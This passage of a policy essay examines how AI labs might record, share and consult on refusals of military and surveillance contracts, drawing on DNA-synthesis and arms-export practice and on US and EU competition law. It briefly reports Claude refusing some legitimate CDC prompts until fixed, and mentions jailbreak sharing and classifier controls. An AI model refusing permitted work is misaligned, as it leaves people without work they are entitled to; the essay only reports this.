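The answer is less certain if the office searches the same records for one suspected foreign agent. The model still has to process the movements of everyone in the city, but the office could say it was not deliberately tracking them. OpenAI's revised terms might allow that search. Anthropic's short phrase might allow it too, since following one person is hardly mass surveillance. But Dataconomy's *Anthropic resumes $200 million US Defense Department contract talks* reports that Anthropic had refused to delete a longer clause, which barred "analysis of bulk acquired data". That clause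 would forbid both searches because it applies to the data, regardless of whom the office is looking for.

Google's clause says its AI "should not" be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". That condition could apply to both uses or only to weapons. If it applies only to weapons, the city-wide project breaches Google's terms, though "should not" may not be binding. If it also applies to surveillance, the office can go ahead as long as somebody supervises.

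### Targets for a person to approve

Suppose a model analyzes drone footage and intelligence reports, then gives an officer a ranked list of 200 targets. The officer approves or rejects each strike.

All four companies' known terms appear to allow this. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take people out of the loop entirely, and called partly autonomous ones vital to defending democracies. According to The Intercept, The Wall Street Journal reported in March that the US command running the bombing of Iran had used Anthropic's models for "target identification", among other things. OpenAI's contract forbids the model to direct weapons "independently", but here the officer decides. Only Google's terms mention target selection, and they allow it with appropriate oversight. The target list would breach xAI's terms only if it were illegal.

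The officer's approval may not be much of a safeguard, though. Reviewing the whole list takes under 17 minutes at five seconds per target, and six hours and 40 minutes at two minutes per target. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to pass a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, arguing that a person with less time than that can end up approving whatever the system proposes. But in five seconds an officer can only notice obvious mistakes, and has no time to check whether a building is still a school.

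Two labs could both promise "human approval" and supply very different systems. None of the published terms specify how much time an officer must have to decide or what evidence the model must show. A lab that refused a contract because the officer had too little time would need to record how much time the contract allowed. Otherwise a rival could truthfully reply that its own contract also required human approval.

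### Where to put the limit

Anthropic wanted its limits in the contract. The Pentagon argued that existing law and policy were enough, while OpenAI relied heavily on software it controls.

#### In the contract

A supplier can use a contract to ban something that is legal but that the supplier considers too dangerous, which matters most for purchased data. It can do this without waiting for Congress, and competitors can easily match the ban by copying the clause word for word.

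But a ban does not help the supplier find out whether the buyer is keeping to it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California called Anthropic's military policy "a purely contractual limit". The company could not enforce it technologically or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. A ban may still deter officials who take contracts seriously or fear a leak.

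Bans also need exceptions for emergencies, and someone has to decide when they apply. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to cross a red line. Anthropic disputes his account of the missile-attack conversation. Whatever was said, no military would want to depend on a phone call during an attack. The parties can avoid much of this problem by writing the exceptions down beforehand, although they will not anticipate every emergency.

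#### In the law

A law that forbids a use applies to every supplier, so no competitor can legally take the work. It would prevent undercutting more completely than anything the companies could write themselves, and it would leave the decision with elected lawmakers. Max Tegmark, in Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026), praised Anthropic's stand but argued that basic rights should not depend on a company's internal policy. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, worries about companies making decisions in warfare, including those about guardrails, that properly belong to states.

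That argument supports passing new laws, but the Pentagon was defending existing ones. Existing law probably permits the location-data project, and the rules on autonomous weapons are largely the Pentagon's own. Bloomberg noted that the Pentagon's policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves the department to decide what is appropriate. Axios reported in April 2026 that Congress was far from passing limits on military AI. A supplier that waits for new laws may have to spend years allowing the use it fears.

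#### In the software

Technical controls can stop a prohibited request as it happens, however the buyer interprets the contract. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) found that the consumer version of ChatGPT refuses to rank people as targets for airstrikes. OpenAI says its checks on the Pentagon include classifiers, programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic had no comparable way to check on Claude. OpenAI's claim that its protections were stronger than Anthropic's is most convincing on technical controls.

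However, software often cannot detect the facts that matter. A classifier can detect a request to map people's movements, but the request may not show whether the office bought the data or had a warrant. The classifier can detect a list of targets but not how long the officer spent on each one, unless the supplier also controls the screen on which the officer approves them. Software can also block work that nobody objects to. In 2025, commercial Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

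A buyer can also negotiate to have the controls loosened or removed. Google has already agreed to adjust its filters on request. OpenAI says it rejected the Pentagon's request for "minimal refusal rates", and that the document containing the phrase was a draft. A government lawyer told The Intercept that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the statement. The Pentagon now says none of its active contracts with OpenAI contain the phrase.

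Technical controls are especially hard for competitors to copy because competitors usually cannot see them. OpenAI's February contract includes a section headed "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it before releasing the document. A rival can match a control only if the refusing lab describes what the control has to achieve, in terms more specific than "adequate monitoring". For example, a rival with different software could still meet a requirement that the supplier be able to read usage logs within a day.

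The two test cases need different mixes of protections. For purchased data, an explicit contract ban matters most, because the use is legal and a classifier may not detect where the data came from. For target approval, nearly everyone accepts the principle of human control, so more depends on the software that sets the pace of approvals and keeps the records. A specific law that applied to every supplier would be better than either, but a company deciding on a contract this month cannot count on one.

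### A form for recording a refusal

The example form below uses public information about Anthropic's refusal and covers only surveillance. The objection to autonomous weapons needs a separate form because different safeguards would have resolved it, and because a competitor might match one refusal but not the other.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Date and outcome | 26 February 2026. Refused a contract term; still willing to supply on other terms |
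| Buyer and users | US Department of Defense, with its contractors and subcontractors |
| Capability | A model on classified networks that can combine records from large datasets |
| Use refused | Analysing bulk data about Americans bought from commercial sources, such as location and browsing records |
| Human control | Makes no difference. Refused even if a person reviews the results |
| Reason | The law allows it without a warrant, and AI can turn scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life |
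| What would make it acceptable | An explicit contract ban on this use |
| Not refused | Lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence |
| Review | After three years, or earlier if the law on purchased data changes |

The date of the refusal is somewhat uncertain. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, but Michael sent him new contract language on 4 March and wrote that the two sides were "very close". Companies using such a form would have to decide whether to date a refusal from the first no or from the end of the talks.

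The three-year review period comes from the EU's rules on arms exports. It suits this refusal because the objection would still apply to a better model. A refusal based on unreliability should be reviewed much sooner, perhaps with each major new model.

With this form, OpenAI could have compared Anthropic's refusal with its own contract on 27 February. The buyer and the capability matched, and the contract's published terms did not clearly rule out the refused use, so OpenAI would have had reason to ask Anthropic about purchased data before signing. The revision of 2 March removed most of the overlap, but OpenAI's contract may still allow searching everyone's records for a single suspect, which Anthropic's form covers.

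## Sharing notice of refusals and consulting before accepting

A notice of refusal helps only if the next supplier sees it before signing the contract. Export control regimes generally circulate each denial to all their members. If AI developers did the same, each notice would go to companies competing for the refused buyer's money. It would probably be better for an independent office to keep the notices confidential and show one to a lab only when the same buyer approaches that lab. Labs would also have to commit to checking with the office, because they might not do so otherwise. Makers of synthetic DNA have had a warning system for years and seldom use it.

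### How DNA companies handle refused orders

Companies that make DNA to order have to turn some customers away, because the wrong buyer could use certain sequences to build a virus. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) recounts that in 2006 a Guardian reporter ordered a segment of smallpox DNA for delivery to a London apartment. If one company declines an order, the customer can take it to another. Seltzer, Isenberg and colleagues call this "venue shopping" in *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* (2026). A customer can also split a dangerous sequence into harmless-looking pieces and buy each from a different company.

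Seven companies formed a consortium in 2006 and worked with the FBI on a way to report suspicious orders. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. In 2009, five large companies founded another group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members now account for most of the world market. They screen customers and sequences, and their common protocol encourages them to tell each other about problematic orders and customers.

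*Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* (Rose, Alexanian and colleagues, 2024) reports that IGSC members rarely share notice of refusals. *Screening State of Play* (Kane and Parker, 2024) gathered answers from 18 organisations in the autumn of 2023, including 14 IGSC members and the consortium itself. Only one of the IGSC respondents mentioned the warning system without prompting, and members are not obliged to use it. Seven respondents knew they could report to the FBI, but only four of them were certain that their own procedures called for it.

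Companies may rarely use the system because they rarely need it. Many respondents had never had an order worth reporting, and those who had reported one had done so only once or twice. But the interviews could not show whether refused customers went on to buy elsewhere, and companies willing to discuss their security were probably among the more careful. A company also gains little by warning its competitors about a customer, and its other customers may wonder what the company says about them.

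Seltzer and colleagues at the research organisation MITRE propose a stronger system. DNA companies would pool data about orders and customers in a network that protected them from liability for sharing it, much as aviation companies pool safety data. The network could then detect split orders and customers who move from one company to the next. It would collect as little data as possible, so that companies and customers would be more likely to accept it. Seltzer and colleagues acknowledge that a voluntary network would need strong incentives to attract members. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan recommended a similar exchange of data to catch malicious DNA customers.

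Much of this design would suit AI contracts, but matching them would be harder than matching DNA sequences, which a computer can compare. Someone has to read two AI contracts to judge whether they allow the same thing.

### What AI developers already share

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, runs a more active exchange. According to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards); threats from people trying to break into or manipulate models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons.

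The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of the shared information, including evaluating models and improving safeguards. It does not include refused customers or contracts in either the kinds of information shared or the permitted uses. A lab that turned down a surveillance contract would have no reason to report the refusal through the Forum, and a lab that learned of the refusal there would have no clear permission to consider it when choosing customers.

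The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that these have helped them make their models safer. It does not say how often members share or give an example of a harm they prevented. The full agreement is not public, as a commenter pointed out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how the Forum enforces it.

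The Forum shows that competing labs can set up a confidential exchange with legal protections. But jailbreaks are easier to share than refusals, because a lab that learns of a jailbreak can fix its model without losing revenue, whereas acting on a competitor's refusal means giving up a sale.

The Forum would also leave out important suppliers. In May 2026 the exchange covered Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Four of the eight companies the Pentagon cleared for classified work that month, including xAI, were not part of it. The Forum plans to try sharing with other AI developers.

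### When a lab should report a refusal

Labs could report every suspicious request, every refusal, or only formal refusals. Reporting every suspicion would overwhelm the system. About 5% of DNA orders raise a flag, according to Rose and colleagues, and reviewing one flag can take several hours. A company with 10,000 orders would have to review about 500 flags, most of them presumably harmless.

Labs should report more than formal refusals, because sales talks often end without one, as when a salesperson mentions that the company's policy may be a problem and the buyer stops calling. A better rule would require a notice once the lab knows who the buyer is and what the buyer wants, and has decided because of the risk not to supply it on the buyer's terms. If the buyer explained the use over the phone, the lab's dated note of the call would be a sufficient record. The lab would not report work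 it turned down because of price or a shortage of staff.

The same rule should cover a lab that rejects one term of a contract, as Anthropic did, and a lab that cuts off an existing customer, as Microsoft did.

Some buyers never approach a lab because its published policy already forbids what they want. The lab could file a standing notice that it refuses a particular use to all buyers. A competitor considering a contract for that use would see the objection and could ask about it. Standing notices should cover only a few specific uses and should not require competitors to consult the lab. Otherwise, a lab with a long list of forbidden uses could slow down much of its competitors' business.

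### Who should receive the notice

Labs could notify each other directly, use a clearing house, or publish their refusals.

| | Direct exchange | Clearing house | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of the refusal | Every member | Members the buyer approaches | Everyone |
| Value to competitors looking for sales | High | Low | High |
| How much detail a lab can safely give | Some | Most | Least |
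| Reaches suppliers that have not joined | No | No | Yes |
| Main weakness | Competitors discuss customers directly | Someone has to run it and pay for it | The buyer may retaliate, and neither side can easily back down |

Direct exchange is the easiest to start because it needs only a list of contacts. But with eight labs, each refusal would reach seven competitors, most of which the buyer might never approach. Any of them could then call the buyer and offer to help.

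Publicly disclosing a refusal lets customers and journalists put pressure on the next supplier, but competitors may take the contract anyway, as Anthropic's refusal showed. Disclosure also reveals the buyer's plans, which many buyers would not forgive.

A lab files its refusal with a clearing house, which does not immediately notify competitors. When another lab receives a serious enquiry, it enters the buyer, the end-user and the intended use. The clearing house shows that lab a refusal notice only if these details match.

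Many buyers negotiate with several labs at once, as the Pentagon did, so a competitor may refuse a contract the day after a lab checks for refusals. The clearing house should therefore keep each enquiry open until the lab signs or drops the contract, and alert the lab if a matching notice arrives.

A lab could abuse the clearing house by searching for every large police force to find one that needs a supplier. To prevent this, the clearing house should log all searches and require proof that the buyer contacted the lab first. Even an honest search has some commercial value, because a lab that finds a match learns that the buyer has one fewer alternative and may pay more. The lab's risk reviewers should see the result and keep it from the sales team, though the sales team may guess it from the delay.

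Rose and colleagues suggest homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data while it stays encrypted, so that DNA companies could share flags without revealing their customers' sequences. AI labs might use it to match buyers' names without giving the clearing house a readable list. People would still have to read the descriptions to judge whether two uses are the same.

The clearing house would need paid staff, given what happened to the DNA industry's first consortium. The Frontier Model Forum could run it, since it already has a confidential channel and legal rules for using it. Another option is a new body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have modelled this body on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, and that it would set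 standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors.

The Chinese news report *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) says the planned authority would also work out how labs should carry out their earlier voluntary safety commitments. A commitment to check for refusals would fit that role. But the founders have not decided who can join, and they do not expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or many developers of open models. The authority's enforcement powers are also unclear.

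### What the notice contains and when it arrives

A lab could divide its notice of refusal into two parts. The first would list the buyer, the end-user, the general type of use and the date, and the clearing house would search only this part. The second would give the lab's reasons for refusing, the human control it required and the safeguards that would have made the contract acceptable. Only a lab whose inquiry matched the first part would see the second.

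To protect trade secrets, both parts should leave out prices, unreleased models and the technical details of safeguards. A competitor needs to know that the refusing lab wanted to read usage logs within a day, but not how its software flags suspicious entries.

Buyers often insist on confidentiality before they describe a project, so a lab that joins the system would need an exception in its confidentiality agreements to notify the clearing house. Some buyers will object, and a supplier outside the system can promise them complete confidentiality. Labs would find the exception easier to introduce if they all adopted the same standard version at once.

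Notice of a refusal has to reach other companies before they accept the same work. Short pieces of DNA can reach a customer within 24 hours and gene-length ones in about a week, according to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025), so a monthly bulletin would come too late for DNA suppliers. AI contracts usually take longer to negotiate, but OpenAI announced its deal with the Pentagon the day after Anthropic's public refusal.

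But notices written in haste can be unreliable. The Frontier Model Forum warns that incident reports are worse when deadlines leave no time for analysis. Labs could avoid this by filing the first part of a notice within two working days of the refusal and the reasons within five. The clearing house should record when each part arrives, since late and missing reports have been common in the arms regimes.

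A notice could last for a fixed period, which a patient buyer can wait out, or until the lab withdraws it, which may be unfair to a buyer that has changed its plans. As a compromise, notices could lapse after a year unless the lab renews them, up to three years in total. Renewing one would take a few minutes and would make the lab consider whether its objection still applied to newer models.

A lab that changes its mind should have to withdraw its notice before it resumes talks with the buyer. Otherwise, a competitor willing to refuse only if others do could not rely on the notice.

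### Classified contracts

A lab cannot send classified details to a clearing house whose staff lack clearances, and sometimes even the existence of the talks is secret. The lab may still be able to describe its objection in general terms. Anthropic was able to explain its objections to the Pentagon's contract publicly without revealing any secret operation, because it was refusing a term rather than a particular mission.

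Employees with security clearances could also consult their counterparts at other labs over a secure government system. This would allow a full discussion, but only if the agency permitted it, and the agency might be able to monitor the conversation.

A second lab that hasn't been told of a refusal can ask the agency offering the contract. Before starting work, the lab could require the agency to state in writing whether another supplier has refused the project or insisted on limits, and reserve the right to end the contract if the answer is false. Similarly, insurers often ask applicants whether other insurers have rejected them. The agency would describe any refusal in its own favour, but the lab would at least know about it.

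### Consulting before accepting

When a lab finds a match, it should pause before signing and question the lab that refused. A senior member of that lab's risk team should answer, since a salesperson would have other reasons to discuss a customer with a competitor. The two labs could talk directly, or the clearing house could pass on the questions without naming either lab. Anonymity makes retaliation harder and reveals less about each company's business. But the lab considering the contract may find it harder to judge how much to trust the answers, and with so few labs it could probably guess who refused.

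When the second lab consults the first, they should discuss the buyer's conduct, the intended use and the safeguards, but not prices or future bids, because competition law limits what rivals can discuss. They do not need to discuss their plans, because the second lab can see that the first still refuses as long as the notice is active.

EU governments have three weeks to answer a consultation about an arms export. Few AI buyers would wait that long, and the Pentagon gave Anthropic only three days to accept its terms. A deadline of five working days, with one extension of the same length for complicated cases, would be more realistic. If the lab that refused the contract didn't reply in time, the second lab could assume it had no objection, as in the EU.

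If the second lab also refuses, it files its own notice. If it accepts, labs would have to agree on whether it discloses nothing, reports only that it accepted, or explains its decision, as EU governments must. An explanation is the most useful, because the first lab may learn that the buyer has agreed to better terms and decide to bid again.

The second lab could limit its explanation to the concerns the first lab raised. For example, it might say that the buyer now needs a warrant for each search. An auditor could confirm that the contract contains this condition without showing the wording to a competitor.

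### Checking the contracts that labs accept

A record of refusals cannot show whether labs are keeping their commitments. Suppose lab B signs a contract that lab A refused, without checking the clearing house. The clearing house has A's notice and nothing from B, just as it would if the buyer had given up. The arms regimes had the same gap in 2002, when they did not collect the information about approvals needed to detect undercutting.

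Someone therefore has to compare the refusals with the contracts that other labs accepted. Labs would not want to show their customer lists to competitors, but each could give an independent auditor a list of its contracts with governments, armed forces, police and other high-risk buyers. The list would need to include each contract's buyer, end-user, use and signing date, and the auditor would also need the clearing house's log of searches. The auditor could then check whether the lab had consulted before signing any contract that matched an earlier notice.

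A small sample of contracts would not be enough. If a lab signed 200 such contracts and skipped the consultation for two, an auditor who read 20 at random would have a 19% chance of finding at least one of the two. A computer could quickly compare all 200 end-users with the notices, and the auditor could then read only the likely matches.

In September, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force then gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Labs could ask the same auditors to check their contracts, though the auditors might need help from people who know procurement.

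The checks would have to continue after a lab joined. The DNA consortium tests companies' screening when they apply for membership but does not require another test afterwards.

The clearing house could also publish yearly totals of notices, matches and consultations, and report how the consultations ended. Publishing only totals would protect individual buyers while still showing whether consultations ever changed a decision. The EU's published figures on arms exports don't show this.

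### False and strategic notices

A lab that lost a contract on price could pretend to have refused it, forcing the winner to consult it and wait for answers, possibly for a week or more. To make this harder, the clearing house could accept a notice only if a senior executive had signed it and the lab had dated records of its decision, which the auditor could inspect. A false notice would still cause some delay, but it could not block the sale.

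A lab might also refuse as a bargaining tactic. Anthropic and the Pentagon were still exchanging contract language six days after Anthropic's public refusal, although Anthropic may well have been ready to lose the contract. If a lab resumes talks, the withdrawal rule at least ensures that competitors that held back find out in time.

Missing notices are likely to be a bigger problem than false ones, judging by the DNA companies. A lab may withhold a notice because it wants other work from the same buyer. The auditor could check that the lab sent a notice for each project its risk team rejected.

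Buyers also need some protection, because they cannot answer an accusation they do not know about. The second lab could tell the buyer that another supplier had raised a concern and ask for its side. But it should be careful with the details. Rose and colleagues point out that telling DNA customers why their orders were flagged can help malicious ones evade screening next time.

### A surveillance contract, day by day

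Suppose a city police department wants a model to combine street-camera footage, licence-plate records and purchased phone locations into a searchable history of residents' movements. Lab A offers to support searches for named suspects if a judge has issued a warrant. The department wants officers to be able to look up anyone, so Lab A refuses. Nine days later, a contractor for the department approaches Lab B about a "public safety analytics" project.

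| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 5 April | A refuses the contract |
| Wednesday 7 April | A's deadline to file the buyer, end-user and type of use |
| Monday 12 April | A's deadline to file its reasons |
| Wednesday 14 April | The contractor approaches B |
| Thursday 15 April | B checks the clearing house and finds a match |
| Friday 16 April | B sends A its questions |
| Wednesday 21 April | A answers, two days before its deadline |
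| Wednesday 28 April | B decides |
| Wednesday 5 May | B's deadline to report its decision |

B finds the match only because it has to enter the end-user as well as the contractor. The project has been renamed, but B's reviewer recognises the plan from A's notice. B asks whether the department rejected the warrant requirement outright. A replies that the department did so twice, and that it also wanted to keep everyone's records for five years, which B had not thought to ask about.

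B might then ask for the same warrant requirement. If the department agrees this time, perhaps because it is running out of suppliers, B can sign without undercutting A, since the contract now meets A's condition. If the department refuses again, B can turn down the contract and file its own notice.

B may also accept the department's original terms, but it must then tell A by 5 May why it considers the risk acceptable and list the contract for the auditor. Neither A nor the clearing house can stop B from accepting.

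As in the two-lab game, A's answers may raise B's estimate of the harm enough that B does better by refusing, as long as B trusts A not to return to the contract. If the answers don't raise the estimate that much, B still gains by accepting, and the consultation has delayed it by only a few days.

The outcome also depends on the department's schedule. If it had approached both labs at the start of April, B's first search would have found nothing, but the clearing house would have alerted B once A filed its notice. If the department had demanded B's signature by 16 April, B would have had to break its commitment or risk losing the contract. A short deadline is much less effective if every other lab the department could turn to has made the same commitment.

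## Staying within competition law

When France consults Germany before licensing a rifle sale, it does what the EU's Common Position requires. If a French and a German gunmaker made the same arrangement, competition authorities could treat them as a cartel. Competition law governs businesses, and a government that refuses an export licence is using public authority rather than competing for customers. An exporter that obeys has made no agreement with its rivals. AI developers have no such protection when they coordinate their own refusals. For American developers, the main risk comes from the Sherman Act, the US competition law of 1890.

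### What section 1 prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court has long read the ban as covering only unreasonable restraints. The ban applies only to agreements between separate parties, so a lab that decides by itself to turn down a customer does not breach it. The Court held in *Colgate* (1919) that a seller may generally announce in advance which customers it will refuse.

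Several labs can lawfully refuse the same contract if each decides independently. But an agreement need not be written down or even spoken. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema chain sent one letter to eight film distributors, asking them to restrict how cheaper cinemas could show their films. Each distributor could see that the other seven had received it. They did much of what it asked, and the US Supreme Court treated that as an agreement among them.

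Courts also ask whether a company's behaviour would make sense without an agreement. This test could count against a lab in the assurance version of the two-lab game, where a lab refuses only because it expects its rival to refuse. A lab that formed that expectation by watching its rival has done nothing illegal, but a plaintiff would argue that no company gives up so much revenue without a promise from its competitors.

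Some agreements, such as price-fixing and bid-rigging, are illegal *per se*. The plaintiff does not have to prove that they did any harm, and the defendants cannot excuse them by pointing to good results. Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the rule of reason. The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harms competition in some market, usually because the companies involved have substantial market power. The defendants can reply that it also helps competition, and the plaintiff can answer that a less restrictive arrangement would have helped just as much.

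Defendants usually lose under the first test and often win under the second. A company that loses a private lawsuit pays three times the damage it caused, and the Justice Department can prosecute the clearest violations as crimes.

### Joint refusals before the Supreme Court

A group boycott is an agreement among competitors not to deal with someone. The Supreme Court has condemned some group boycotts outright and judged others by their effects.

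In the 1930s, American dressmakers who resented cheap copies of their designs formed the Fashion Originators' Guild and refused to supply shops that stocked the copies. The Guild sent inspectors into shops, audited its members' books, fined members who sold to banned retailers, and ran tribunals to decide whether one dress copied another. In *Fashion Originators' Guild* (1941), the Supreme Court held the boycott illegal and gave no weight to the argument that copying seriously harmed the designers. It objected that the Guild had set itself up as an "extra-governmental agency" with its own rules and courts. A clearing house for AI refusals would also need people to decide whether two contracts match, and auditors to check what members had signed. It would resemble the Guild much more closely if it punished members for accepting a contract.

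By 1985 the Court was less willing to condemn every joint refusal automatically. Northwest Wholesale Stationers, a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops, had expelled a member without a hearing. The Court ruled that the expulsion was not automatically illegal unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something that shops needed to compete. It explained that the boycotts it had condemned outright generally came from firms that dominated a market and were trying to cut off a competitor.

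AI labs could take only some comfort from that decision. They would be refusing a buyer rather than shutting out a rival, but so were the lawyers in *Superior Court Trial Lawyers* (1990). About 100 of them handled most of the court-appointed criminal defence work for poor defendants in Washington, DC. The city paid them $30 an hour in court and $20 an hour for other work. In 1983 they jointly stopped taking new cases until it paid more, and within weeks it raised both rates to $35. The Court held the boycott illegal in itself, even though the buyer was a government and the Court was prepared to assume that the old rates had been too low and that the increase had led to better legal representation.

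The lawyers claimed that their boycott was political speech, like the one in *Claiborne Hardware* (1982), in which Black residents of a Mississippi county refused to shop with white merchants until they won equal treatment. The Court answered that the residents had sought rights, whereas the lawyers wanted more money for themselves. Labs that turned down a surveillance contract together would be giving up money, which puts them closer to the residents. But the labs would be competing sellers, while the residents were customers.

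A prosecutor could also argue that a limit on use is a term of sale, like price. In *Paramount Famous Lasky* (1930), distributors that controlled about 60% of the film business had agreed to supply cinemas only on a standard contract that sent disputes to arbitration. The Supreme Court struck this down, even though one company acting alone could sensibly ask for arbitration. An agreement among labs not to sell to the Pentagon without a ban on mass surveillance has much the same structure. If the Pentagon had asked for bids, an agreement not to bid could also count as bid-rigging, which is a crime.

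Even if a court agreed to look at effects, the labs would have trouble with their main argument. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Court held that nobody can defend a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Dentists in Indiana lost a similar case in 1986. They had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers, arguing that insurers would misread them and patients would suffer.

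AI labs would argue that competition for dangerous contracts leads to dangerous uses. But the people they wanted to protect, such as residents whose movements a police department could map, are not even parties to the sale, and American competition law generally does not count protecting them as a benefit to competition. No court has decided whether a joint refusal on grounds of conscience is illegal in itself, but given these precedents, the labs could easily lose under either test.

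Foreign buyers are a partial exception. Under a 1982 law, the Sherman Act generally does not cover export trade unless it has a direct, substantial and foreseeable effect on American commerce or on an American exporter. An agreement among US labs not to supply a foreign police force might therefore fall outside the Act, though the buyer's country may have competition laws that apply.

### The same agreement under EU law

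Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between businesses whose object or effect is to restrict competition. It also covers "concerted practices", in which companies coordinate without reaching an agreement. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. A plain agreement to refuse a buyer would probably count as restricting competition by object, in which case the European Commission would not have to prove any effects.

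In 2013, the Court of Justice considered a similar refusal by three Slovak banks, which had agreed to close the accounts of Akcenta, a Czech currency dealer that they said was operating in Slovakia without a licence. The Court held that enforcing the law was a job for public authorities and that Akcenta's alleged illegality did not excuse the agreement. Akcenta competed with the banks for currency business, while a buyer refused by AI labs usually would not compete with them. But the banks at least alleged that their customer was breaking the law, whereas Anthropic objected to uses that the law may well allow.

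Unlike the American *per se* rule, EU law lets companies defend even the most serious restrictions. They must show that the agreement improves production or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition in the market. Labs would struggle to show that consumers benefit fairly, because the consumer here is the buyer they refused.

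The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors are more encouraging about sharing information. They count upholding human rights as a sustainability aim. They also allow competitors to keep a common database of suppliers with bad practices, or of distributors who sell goods unsustainably, provided nobody has to stop dealing with the companies listed. The guidelines do not mention a register of refused AI buyers, but a lab could reasonably argue that it is the same kind of database.

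### From a published policy to an agreement

No court has ranked the arrangements that labs might adopt, so the grades below are only an inference from the cases.

| Arrangement | Risk | What a court would ask | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab publishes its own policy | Low | Did it decide alone? | Offering to refuse if competitors do |
| An independent body sets a standard | Low to moderate | Who controlled the outcome? | Labs voting to keep out a rival |
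| Labs share notices of past refusals | Moderate | Is this a warning or a blacklist? | Sending every name to every competitor |
| A lab consults before bidding | Moderate to high | What did the labs learn about each other's plans? | Discussing whether to bid, or at what price |
| Labs agree to refuse | High | Can anything justify it? | Large combined market share; penalties for accepting |

A published policy is safest when it is unconditional. In the assurance game, a lab's most useful announcement would be that it will refuse as long as its rival does. Legally, that is an offer, and a rival that accepts it has made an agreement. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, can act even against an offer that nobody accepts. A lab that wants to reassure its competitors would do better to state what it refuses and why, as Anthropic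 did, and let them draw their own conclusions.

Independent standards are common and mostly lawful, but companies have abused them. In 1980 a private fire-safety association was about to vote on allowing plastic electrical conduit in its model code. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 new members to attend the meeting, and the proposal lost by four votes. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Supreme Court held the largest of those makers liable. If the standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning wrote rules about risky contracts, a smaller lab could make the same complaint. The risk would be lower if outsiders controlled the vote and the standard described safeguards, such as a minimum time for an officer to review a target. It would be much higher if the standard named buyers or required members to boycott anyone.

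Two old Supreme Court cases with opposite outcomes bear on whether labs may share notices of past refusals. In *Eastern States Retail Lumber Dealers' Association* (1914), timber retailers had circulated lists of wholesalers who also sold directly to the public. Nobody had promised to boycott the listed wholesalers, but the Court found a conspiracy because the lists had no other purpose. In *Cement Manufacturers' Protective Association* (1925), cement makers had told each other about contractors who ordered the full amount of cement for one job from each of several suppliers. The Court found this lawful because it helped the makers avoid filling deceitful orders, and each maker still decided for itself what to do.

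Refusal notices fall somewhere between the two. A notice that a buyer had renamed its project and hidden the end user would be close to the cement case, but a notice that the buyer openly wants something the lab dislikes is harder to defend as protection against fraud. Notices would be easier to defend if a clearing house showed them only to labs the same buyer had approached, because a blacklist works by reaching everyone.

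Consultation is riskier because it happens while the second lab is still deciding. Standard federal terms for fixed-price contracts have long required bidders to certify that they have not consulted competitors about their intention to bid for the purpose of restricting competition. A lab that asks its rival directly about a refusal reveals that it is considering the work. Sending anonymous questions through the clearing house would avoid most of this risk. A promise to wait five working days before signing is an agreement among competitors, but it restricts only the timing of a sale, which each lab remains free to make.

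In every arrangement except a lab's own policy, each lab should be free to accept the contract without a penalty and should write down its own reasons if it refuses. Such an arrangement should address a specific risk and should not cover prices or which lab serves which customers. Someone other than the labs should run the exchange.

Market power is harder to design around. An arrangement that covers two labs out of ten would achieve little and raise little legal concern. If it covers all ten, it might work, but it would then have the market power that concerned the Court in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*.

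Competition law gives labs the most freedom in the assurance game, where a carefully run notice system may be enough to sustain a refusal. Labs in the prisoner's dilemma would need a binding promise or a penalty, and section 1 is strictest when competitors impose these on each other.

### The dispute over slowing AI development

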